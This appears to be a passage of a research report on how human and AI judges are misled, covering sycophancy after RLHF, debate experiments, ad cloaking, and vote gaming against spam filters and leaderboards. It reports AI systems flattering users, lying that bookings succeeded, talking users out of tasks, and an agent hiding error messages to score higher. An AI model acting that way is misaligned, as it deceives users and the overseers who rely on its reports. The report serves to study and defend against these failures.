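Two defences did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

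Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment shows how training on such verdicts affects a model, not how many real users would give them. They also point out that annotators are harder to target than users, because a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn only what works on annotators on average, whereas a chatbot with a memory of its user can learn what works on that person.

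A milder version of this happened with a commercial chatbot in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

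OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. The release finished on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

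No adversary took part, and the users' verdicts were honest. The account is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. But it does show a real developer in the position that the previous section described. The users' verdicts helped to train the model and then to approve it, so the approval had the same weakness as the training. The warning came from testers who judged by a different standard.

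### More time and access to sources

Judges can be much more accurate when they have access to the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people who saw only a difficult question from the QuALITY test and two possible answers chose correctly 60% of the time. The test's creators had reported 89% for annotators who could read the text.

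The source helps only if the judge has time to use it. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the passage, but even before the model was trained with RLHF, they were right only 57% to 59% of the time. People who saw no passage in the other study were about as accurate. However, the two studies used different questions, and Wen's readers also had to resist an argument that was often wrong. Neither study varied the time limit, so it is unknown how much an extra ten minutes would help.

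It may also help to direct judges towards the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading two opposing arguments. Among those who explained their verdicts, the ones who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better reasoners may be more interested in physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look for it would help.

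### Help from an AI assistant

Reading every source takes a lot of time, so developers also give judges an AI assistant that suggests answers or points out flaws. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that a judge who receives a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly found that judges were hard to help when they could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right.

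Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 people and 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, cases of possible deception by AI systems, and plans an AI agent might carry out. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted. In one condition, the judges also saw up to three answers suggested by a Claude Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short justification.

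Judges' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items the model got right when working alone, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. Because the model was wrong on about 35% of all items, the share of items on which people could correct it fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A second form of help, in which a Gemini model split each task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but had a similar effect on corrections.

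Judges lose accuracy where they are most useful. If the assistant resembles the policy, the two will probably make similar mistakes, and those are the mistakes the developer needs people to catch. When judges assessed detailed plans that were unsafe, they were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the suggested answers and 84.9% with the divided tasks. Showing alternatives didn't solve the problem either. On a set of items about deception by AI systems, when the assistant's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, judges who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time.

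Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused every difference between conditions. The assistants also had no web search, which may have hurt their performance on factual questions. Some tasks did benefit greatly, including a set of questions about bias and fairness where both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. A developer therefore can't tell from an average gain whether an assistant is helping judges catch the policy's errors or leading them to repeat those errors.

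### Setting a second AI against the first

Debate is meant to counter one-sided persuasion by adding an opponent. In the method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. With the pesticide summaries, the second system would earn its reward by pointing to the page about the bees. The judge would then have to check one page instead of searching 40. The proposal depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

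The experiment by Khan and colleagues produced the best early result for debate. Judges answered questions about a story that the AI debaters could read but they could not, and software marked each quotation as genuine or unverified. After three rounds of argument, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, almost as often as annotators who had the text. They were right 78% of the time when they could instead question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

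The researchers also made the systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. In tests with AI judges, the added persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate when the judge heard from a single adviser. Ordinary RLHF resembles the single-adviser setup, because the judge hears only from the system being trained to win approval.

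The conditions were favourable, though. Every question had two possible answers, exactly one of them right, the evidence was in a single text, and nobody could pass off an invented quotation as genuine. Later experiments that did not have all of these advantages found smaller gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised accuracy by 6.9% overall among people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

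Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a false general belief about the subject. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate helped, but more than 40% of verdicts were still wrong, on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time.

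People who remained very confident after a debate were more often correct. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, accuracy was 61.3% for all judgments and 75% for those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could use only these confident judgments, but they made up just 27.6% of the total. Doing so would be risky without an opposing debater, because Wen and colleagues found that their trained policy led readers to accept more wrong answers with complete confidence.

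Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the people with AI judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether an opponent is enough to counter misleading rhetoric. They wrote debates in which both sides stuck to the facts of the story, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness of human judgment. The rewritten speeches were longer, used more jargon, relied more on flawed logic, or were better at making an early impression stick. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI models. Each of 369 people then read one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the real culprit.

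The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong, by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single technique. It also did not show what happens when both sides manipulate, which training would probably produce, since both are rewarded for winning.

Only 30% of the participants could identify the side that was manipulating them. Of those, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others, so training judges to recognise the techniques might help. Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can correct for this order effect cheaply by showing each debate in both orders to different judges.

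Most of these experiments tested how well people judge a finished debate, but a reward has to withstand a policy that keeps adapting to it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four kinds of contest between a supervisor and a stronger AI system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the gap grew.

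*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate during training, with a weaker AI model rather than a human as the judge. The policy solved mathematics problems, and the researchers checked its answers but didn't use the results for training. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, as happens when a reward model is over-optimised. When it also saw a critic's objections, its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, against 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued, which matters because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop.

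The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the judge favoured longer objections, so the critic's objections grew until it won almost every time, even against correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also stops an honest critic from explaining a flaw that needs more words.

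## Judges who are shown only part of the evidence

When an adversary hides evidence, a judge who correctly assesses what they saw still reaches the wrong verdict about what everyone else receives. If annotators receive a copy of the pesticide study without the page about bees, another hour of reading will only make them more certain that summary B is better. Extra time could have helped the readers in the persuasion experiments, but it can't help these annotators find a fact that is missing from their copy.

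Most of the evidence comes from content moderation, where people who sell scams and counterfeit goods have good reason to hide them from reviewers.

### Pages that change when a reviewer visits

Cloaking means showing reviewers something different from what everyone else sees. *Addressing Cloaking So People See More Authentic Posts* (Leathern and Chang, 2017) explains how it worked against Facebook's reviewers. A reviewer who clicked a link in an ad reached one page, while people who clicked the same link in the Facebook app reached another, often one for diet pills or a muscle-building scam. Honest sites also vary their pages, for example to fit a phone screen, so a difference between two visits does not by itself prove cloaking.

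In 2016, Google researchers Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues published *Cloak of Visibility*, a broad measurement of cloaking. They examined ten cloaking programs sold in underground forums for $167 to $13,188, then built a detector that fetched each page repeatedly in 11 guises, including a phone, a desktop browser and Google's own crawler (the program that collects pages for the search engine), and compared the results.

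The detector correctly classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled pages. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. Overall accuracy was high despite the 18% miss rate because about four-fifths of the pages were honest.

The researchers then ran the detector on 135,577 search results and ads for terms that attract fraud. It flagged 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of ads for health products and software. If its error rates were the same on the ads as in the test, about 17% of the flagged ads were not cloaked. But it would also have missed about as many cloaked ads, so the 4.9% estimate would still be roughly right.

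These figures apply only to high-risk terms. An earlier study that Invernizzi and colleagues cite found cloaked results in just 2.2% of searches for trending terms. The figures also measure how many sites tried to hide from Google's automated crawler, not how many fooled Google or its human reviewers.

Recent figures on cloaking come mostly from companies that police ads, and they count different things. According to PropellerAds' *Ads Safety Report Q1 2026* (2026), cloaking accounted for 68.1% of the advertisers that the ad network suspended that quarter. The share of all ads that use cloaking may be far smaller, because this figure covers only advertisers that were caught. Cloaking is also still sold commercially. Kelley (2026), in *1Campaign*, describes a service that helps attackers get phishing pages past Google Ads' screening.

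Google says its AI tools caught over 99% of policy-violating ads in 2025 before anyone saw them (Associated Press, 2026). That rate can include only the violations that Google eventually found, so an ad that stays hidden from Google doesn't lower it.

An adversary can also hide harmful behavior until the review is over. Saleh (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, found 19 apps that did this, all of which had appeared in Apple's App Store within 12 days. Apple had approved them as harmless tools, such as a shop ledger, according to the investigation as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*. Once a user opened one, it turned into an imitation of Meta's advertising software and took over the user's Facebook session. Apple removed all 19 the day after Saleh published. Heer (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank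 First as Apple Ads*, notes that Apple's rules already prohibited hidden features and that the apps came from different developer accounts, so the threat of a ban did not seem to deter anyone.

The effect of cloaking on a trained filter should depend on what the platform attaches the reviewer's label to. If it attaches "acceptable" to the harmless page the reviewer saw, the label is correct and does no damage. If it attaches the label to something the harmless page and the scam page share, such as the link, the advertiser's account or the wording of the ad, the filter learns to treat features of the scam as acceptable. This is an inference from how such filters learn. The studies above counted cloaked pages but did not measure their effect on any filter.

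### Words that outsiders do not recognise

A moderator can see a whole post and still lack the evidence to judge it if the post uses coded language. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that promote eating disorders through words and images that only members of the community understand. The codes change quickly, so a moderator who learned last year's codes may miss newer ones.

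People can recognise coded posts if they have the right training. For *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), two annotators practised on 150 posts and then looked for indirect or coded meanings in a larger collection. They agreed closely on which posts had them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.852 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that moderators who miss coded posts may do so more from lack of knowledge than from carelessness. It isn't proof, since two people with the same training could overlook the same codes and agree just as closely.

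An author who hides a post's meaning from moderators also makes it harder for readers to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with seven language models and 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation whose key terms were disguised to different degrees. As the disguise got heavier, the models detected the misinformation less often, but the terms also became harder to understand. An author who wants a wide audience therefore can't disguise a message completely. This limit is weaker in a closed community that already knows the code. The experiment used language models in place of human moderators and readers, and covered only one topic, in English.

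### Removing the scams that regulators would find

Meta and the regulators judging it are a harder case. Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search for ads on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2025, Reuters published an investigation, also carried by Carrier Management, into internal Meta documents about how the company responded to regulators.

According to the documents, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. It knew that Japanese regulators searched the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, searched for them repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually they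 went four days without finding any. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States and Europe, with a list for each country of keywords that regulators were likely to search for.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters this wasn't misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms and said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

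A company can attack the judge by deleting real scams if it chooses which ones to delete in order to mislead regulators. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 ads, of which 10,000 are scams, and the regulators' searches bring up 1,000 ads, of which 200 are scams. If the company deletes those 200, the regulators find none, but the share of scams on the platform falls only from 10% to 9.8%. Although each deletion protects users, regulators who treat their searches as a sample of the platform will badly underestimate how many scams remain.

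Stone's argument that a cleaner library means a cleaner platform works only if the searches are a fair sample, and they aren't when Meta cleans up their results first. However, a company that sincerely wanted to remove scams might also start with the keywords most likely to find them. Users' reports also fell, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the library, although people report only the scams they recognise. The wording of the documents makes the less innocent explanation more likely, but the investigation doesn't establish that the clean-up caused Japan's decision.

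Outside judges often depend on the company they are judging for evidence about it. The European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta is in noncompliance*, the Commission was concerned that Meta's burdensome procedures may have left researchers with partial or unreliable information.

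In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the Commission added that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from scam ads, which users in the EU had seen billions of times. Meta "firmly" rejected these later findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Both sets of findings are preliminary.

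### When hiding a failure earns a better score

A policy can learn to hide evidence without any outside adversary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mathematically analyzes the case where a judge sees only part of what happens as an AI agent carries out a task (partial observability).

Write G for the true value of what the agent did. The judge doesn't see everything, so several different events might explain what is on the screen. The judge weighs the value of each by how likely it seems, and arrives at an average, G_obs. With enough verdicts, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, so it trains the policy to produce whatever looks best. The judge's overestimate of a particular outcome is:

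E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Lang and colleagues say that a policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with the truly best policy, if on average the judge overestimates it more and scores it higher.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the judge sees only the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because nobody knows that it needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the installation, so the judge gives the log a score of 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

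| What the agent does | True average value | Average score from the judge | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Reporting errors is the best policy, but hiding them scores higher, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. The judge reads the log correctly but guesses wrong about what an empty log means.

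A more suspicious judge would fix the problem in this example. A judge who thought an empty log had more than a 50% chance of concealing a failure would score it below −2, and the agent would do better to report the error. Lang and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that the agent's behaviour switches exactly where the theory predicts.

But too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the judge assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the task, the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the judge would rather not read. They prove that whenever RLHF prefers policies that aren't truly the best, those policies must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

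Lang and colleagues also tried a training method that accounted for what the judge could see and believed. It produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, different values for the hidden outcomes would have led to the same verdicts, so the right values could not be inferred from the verdicts. The method also requires a specification of the judge's beliefs, which is easy to provide for a simulated judge but hard for a real one.

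### Customers who thank an agent for failing

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows what can happen when a model keeps learning from people who can't see the result of its work. Two small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each handled 30 conversations a day for 30 days, with customers played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model read each customer's final reaction, and every night the agent trained on the conversations that appeared to have gone well. The customers saw only the conversation, not the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked.

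One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said nothing else was needed, so the conversation was accepted as a lesson. In the experiment, 80% of the accepted lessons came from conversations in which the agent failed and the customer thanked it. The model that read the customers' reactions didn't cause these errors, because the thanks were sincere.

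In 292 conversations before any training, the customers' reactions to the shop's work were fairly informative. The reader detected approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones. For the airline, it detected approval after only 6% of completed tasks but 30% of failed ones, so approval was a sign of failure. The agent should refuse some airline requests, which may be why customers were less pleased when it completed its task.

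The larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. The customers did not cause all of this decline, since the same model fell too, to 13%, when trained only on conversations that had really succeeded. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The effect was clearer on airline tasks, where the model trained on real successes finished at 35% and the one trained on reactions at 2%. The smaller model ended slightly higher overall when it learned from reactions (15%) than from real successes (13%).

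Kongsilp ran a separate experiment in which simulated shoppers knew whether they had received the right product. With the same reader of reactions, four of five runs stayed close for two weeks to runs trained on the true outcomes. Those four then declined too, although few of their lessons were wrong, so seeing the outcome helped but was not enough. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result. Neither experiment included an adversary, but one who could control what customers saw would not need to influence their opinions.

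### Judging what users actually receive

The best defence against hidden evidence is to have judges examine samples of what users receive instead of what the adversary submits, because a scammer can hide a scam from reviewers but has to show it to customers.

In 2017, Facebook began comparing what its apps' users received with what its internal systems saw. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed going further by having the search engine attach to each link a short fingerprint of the page its crawler had seen. The user's browser would check the fingerprint against the page that arrived and warn the user if the two differed too much. Scammers could no longer escape detection by recognising the reviewer, because any user's browser might be checking. However, news sites and other honest pages change between visits, which would cause false alarms. Another version, in which browsers send anonymous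 reports to a central service, raises privacy concerns.

Sampling also gives a fairer picture of a whole platform. For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report for the UK regulator Ofcom, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had worked on fraud at online platforms. They said that teams at larger platforms regularly review random samples of ad impressions, where each impression is one occasion on which a user sees an ad. An ad with a million impressions is much more likely to be sampled than one with ten, so the result reflects what users see. The interviewees also wanted public ad libraries to offer random samples weighted by impressions or spending. In the example of the 10,000 scams, a random sample of ads after the clean-up would still contain about 9.8% scams, because the company would not know in advance which ads the regulators would examine.

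A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If n is the number of impressions examined and p is the share that are scams, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Finding 50 scams in 1,000 impressions gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Rare harms are much harder to find this way. If a scam accounts for one impression in 10,000, about 90% of samples of 1,000 impressions will not include it.

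The reviewer also has to examine a record of what the user received, because cloaking software may show the harmless page if the reviewer opens the link again from the office. The record should extend far enough to include the harm. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that platforms tend to check only the page one click beyond the ad, so they could miss a scam that begins on the next page. For apps that change after approval, sampling has to continue after release. Sampling can also bring a judge the right post when the harm is in coded language, but the judge has to know the code to recognize it.

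An AI agent's developer can apply the same idea by giving judges the full record of some randomly chosen tasks, including the error messages and the final state of any database. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of these verdicts with many that rely on a partial view and take less effort. An AI model can also read the records. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that small models deceived less when their training included a monitor that did so. A full record may run to thousands of lines, and if human judges don't have time to read it all, the policy can go back to persuading them.

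## False votes in spam filters, chatbots and leaderboards

A false vote is one that an adversary submits from an account they control. The adversary does not have to fool the other judges, because the system counts the adversary as a judge.

In principle, false votes are easier to correct than the errors of deceived judges, because honest people will still judge the mislabelled items correctly. But to know which items to show them, the developer has to tell false votes from honest ones. Email providers have been trying to do this the longest.

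### Voting for spam

Google tells Gmail users that they help stop spam when they vote with their clicks. In the reputation system that Taylor and colleagues described in 2007, Google used automatic classification and users' clicks to count the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or domain name. Messages from sources with very low scores went straight into the spam category, and scores could change very quickly.

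A "Not Spam" click can help a spammer with every later message from the same address. If a source's reputation were just the share of clicks in its favour, a spammer with 300 honest complaints and no honest support could raise it from zero to 70% with 700 false votes. The real score was harder to move because it also used automatic classification.

Spammers started voting for their own mail. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, called this vote gaming and studied it in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. The spammers used bots (automated programs) to control email accounts they had broken into and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter then treated the spam as legitimate, so the spammers could keep using the same internet addresses for longer.

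Ramachandran and colleagues looked for these accounts by clustering, or grouping accounts that behave alike. They identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find compromised accounts that send spam. Those methods probably missed so many because an account used only for voting may send nothing at all, and honest users also click "not spam" when they find a misfiled message.

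Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many votes they involved or whether any of them worked, so we can't tell from this account how much damage they did.

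False votes can also be complaints against legitimate content. In 2017, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post about using Google's systems to take out a competitor. Some attackers instead add fake likes to innocent people's content, hoping the platform will punish the owner. A platform that penalises whoever appears to benefit from false votes may therefore punish the person the attacker is targeting.

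### Correct labels that ruin a filter

An adversary can sometimes ruin a spam filter even when every message is labelled correctly. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the adversary could send messages to the victim, but that all of them would be correctly labelled as spam.

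SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in the two kinds of mail. Leaving aside an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "meeting" appears in 10 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.02), or about 0.09, so the word is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the filter then trains on 101 more spam messages that all contain "meeting", the score rises to about 0.52 and the word becomes useless as evidence.

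The attack did this to tens of thousands of ordinary words at once. With control of 1% of the training messages, it made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without the filter. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting how much any one message could contribute would probably have weakened this version considerably.

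Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, which a company might use to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. An adversary who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change how the filter classified it in 60% of cases. However, the experiment used only 20 target messages, and the attack required 300 messages for each.

Here the adversary influences what people judge, not who judges or what they decide. All the recorded verdicts are correct, so this isn't strictly an attack on the judge. But it matters for defence, because a search for false votes or wrong labels would find nothing.

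### Why low turnout makes false votes cheap

Taylor and colleagues reported that many Gmail users rarely or never voted with the spam buttons, and that a large number hardly ever looked in their spam folder. Honest "Not Spam" votes, which spammers want to imitate, were therefore especially scarce.

Turnout can be even lower for chatbots. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. If N is the number of messages, r is the share that receive an honest heart and F is the number of false hearts, then:

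false share of hearts = F / (F + rN)

A million messages produce about 1,000 honest hearts, so 1,000 false ones would make up half of all hearts. If every message received an honest verdict, 1,000 false votes would be only 0.1% of the total. Messages without a heart don't protect the system much. Meta recorded them all as negative examples, but most users don't give hearts to good or bad answers, so the few hearts provide most of the information about which answers people prefer.

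Meta's actual training set was larger than this example, with a million conversations, about 100,000 of which had hearts. If those hearts were all different, they would correspond to roughly 100 million messages, and 1,000 false hearts would be only about 1% of the total. But an adversary interested in one subject would need far fewer. If one message in 10,000 were about the pesticide, those 10,000 messages would receive about 10 honest hearts, so 11 false ones would be a majority on that subject.

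Training can also amplify a small pattern in the votes. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. When Han and colleagues trained a policy with a strong weight on predicted hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This pattern came from honest users, but hearts from fake accounts would enter training the same way.

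Low turnout also makes tests easier to distort. Meta compared versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The more moderately trained version received 9.7% more hearts than the original, or about 97 more per million messages (95% confidence interval 7 to 187). An adversary could create a gain of that size by giving one version about 100 false hearts. That would be difficult because Meta assigned users to versions at random, but it would be easier if the versions were recognisably different.

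Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model to decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. Across ten versions, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the hearts users gave. Even this strong correlation wouldn't reveal false votes if the same accounts were active before and after release. The separate checks are more useful because some rely on trained annotators, whom an outsider can't join by opening an account. The safety check would help less. Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in the reward model's training data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the model's bias against justified refusals, but a harmless-looking summary that leaves out the bees would probably pass a safety check.

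The study doesn't report a coordinated attack on Meta's chatbot, and the calculations only show how few false hearts an adversary might need. Experiments on smaller models provide more direct evidence. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user's votes could lastingly change what a feedback-trained model states as fact. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and trained on unfiltered feedback, so a company that screens votes first may be better protected.

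### Moving a leaderboard

Arena and similar websites turn visitors' votes into a public ranking of chatbots, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, which gives companies a reason to cheat. The votes can also train reward models, as they did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank in simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it would take roughly a thousand votes to change a simulated leaderboard.

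Honest votes dilute false ones to some extent. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, with a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes, fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes could often move a model up two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes already cast. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so at that rate the same improvement might take up to 100,000 manipulated votes.

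This estimate is much higher than the few hundred votes that Min and colleagues needed on a leaderboard with 1.7 million votes. The studies used different strategies and models, and the number of false votes needed depends on more than the leaderboard's size. Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to move were those just below a group of rivals with slightly higher scores, because a small gain can take such a model past several of them. The number of false votes needed to raise one model by one place is therefore a poor guide to how many another model would need. All three studies worked on copies or simulations of the leaderboard, so none tested whether the live site could spot an attack.

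Fleisig and colleagues also found a parallel to the SpamBayes attack. People who vote honestly can still distort a ranking by choosing questions that favour one model. With up to 10,000 such votes added to the 100,000, some models rose by as many as 15 places. Checking the votes for sincerity wouldn't help, since they were all sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions of one kind can't decide the result. The operator would then have to decide what counts as a group, and an adversary might find a strength that a model shows in many groups.

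### Comparing the new model with the old

A developer can look for the effects of false votes without knowing which votes are false. Bursztein recommends comparing each new filter with the one it will replace. In a "dark launch", both filters process the same live traffic, but only the old one's decisions take effect. Engineers then examine where the two disagree. Developers can also replay past traffic or try the new filter on a small fraction of users. Bursztein also recommends a curated set of examples that every new filter must classify correctly.

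This works best when an attack changes many decisions. Nelson and colleagues tried a similar check on individual messages. They trained a small filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse. The check rejected every message from the broad attack and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages they tested. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage affected one future email and the test mail contained nothing like it.

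Chatbots have the same weakness. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the manipulated models did about as well as before on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who compared only overall scores would have missed the manipulation. In the worked example of 1,000 comparisons, reversing every decision about the pesticide would change 5% of the total, and an ordinary update might change just as many. Listing the subjects on which the new model differs most from the old would make the change easier to find, and a toxicologist could then check the decisions about the pesticide.

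Taylor and colleagues noted that the source and content of a spam campaign can change by the hour, so a filter that isn't updated will soon be out of date. A patient adversary could spread false votes over several updates, each of which would look normal beside the one before it. Comparing new versions with an older model the developer trusts, as well as with the previous version, would expose gradual changes, but it would also flag more legitimate ones.

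### Finding accounts that act together

If the developer can identify the false accounts, it can remove their votes and retrain the model. Clustering accounts by their behavior helps find them, because an adversary usually needs many accounts to do the same thing. On a leaderboard, Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always improve one model's position, since an honest person's choices should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it.

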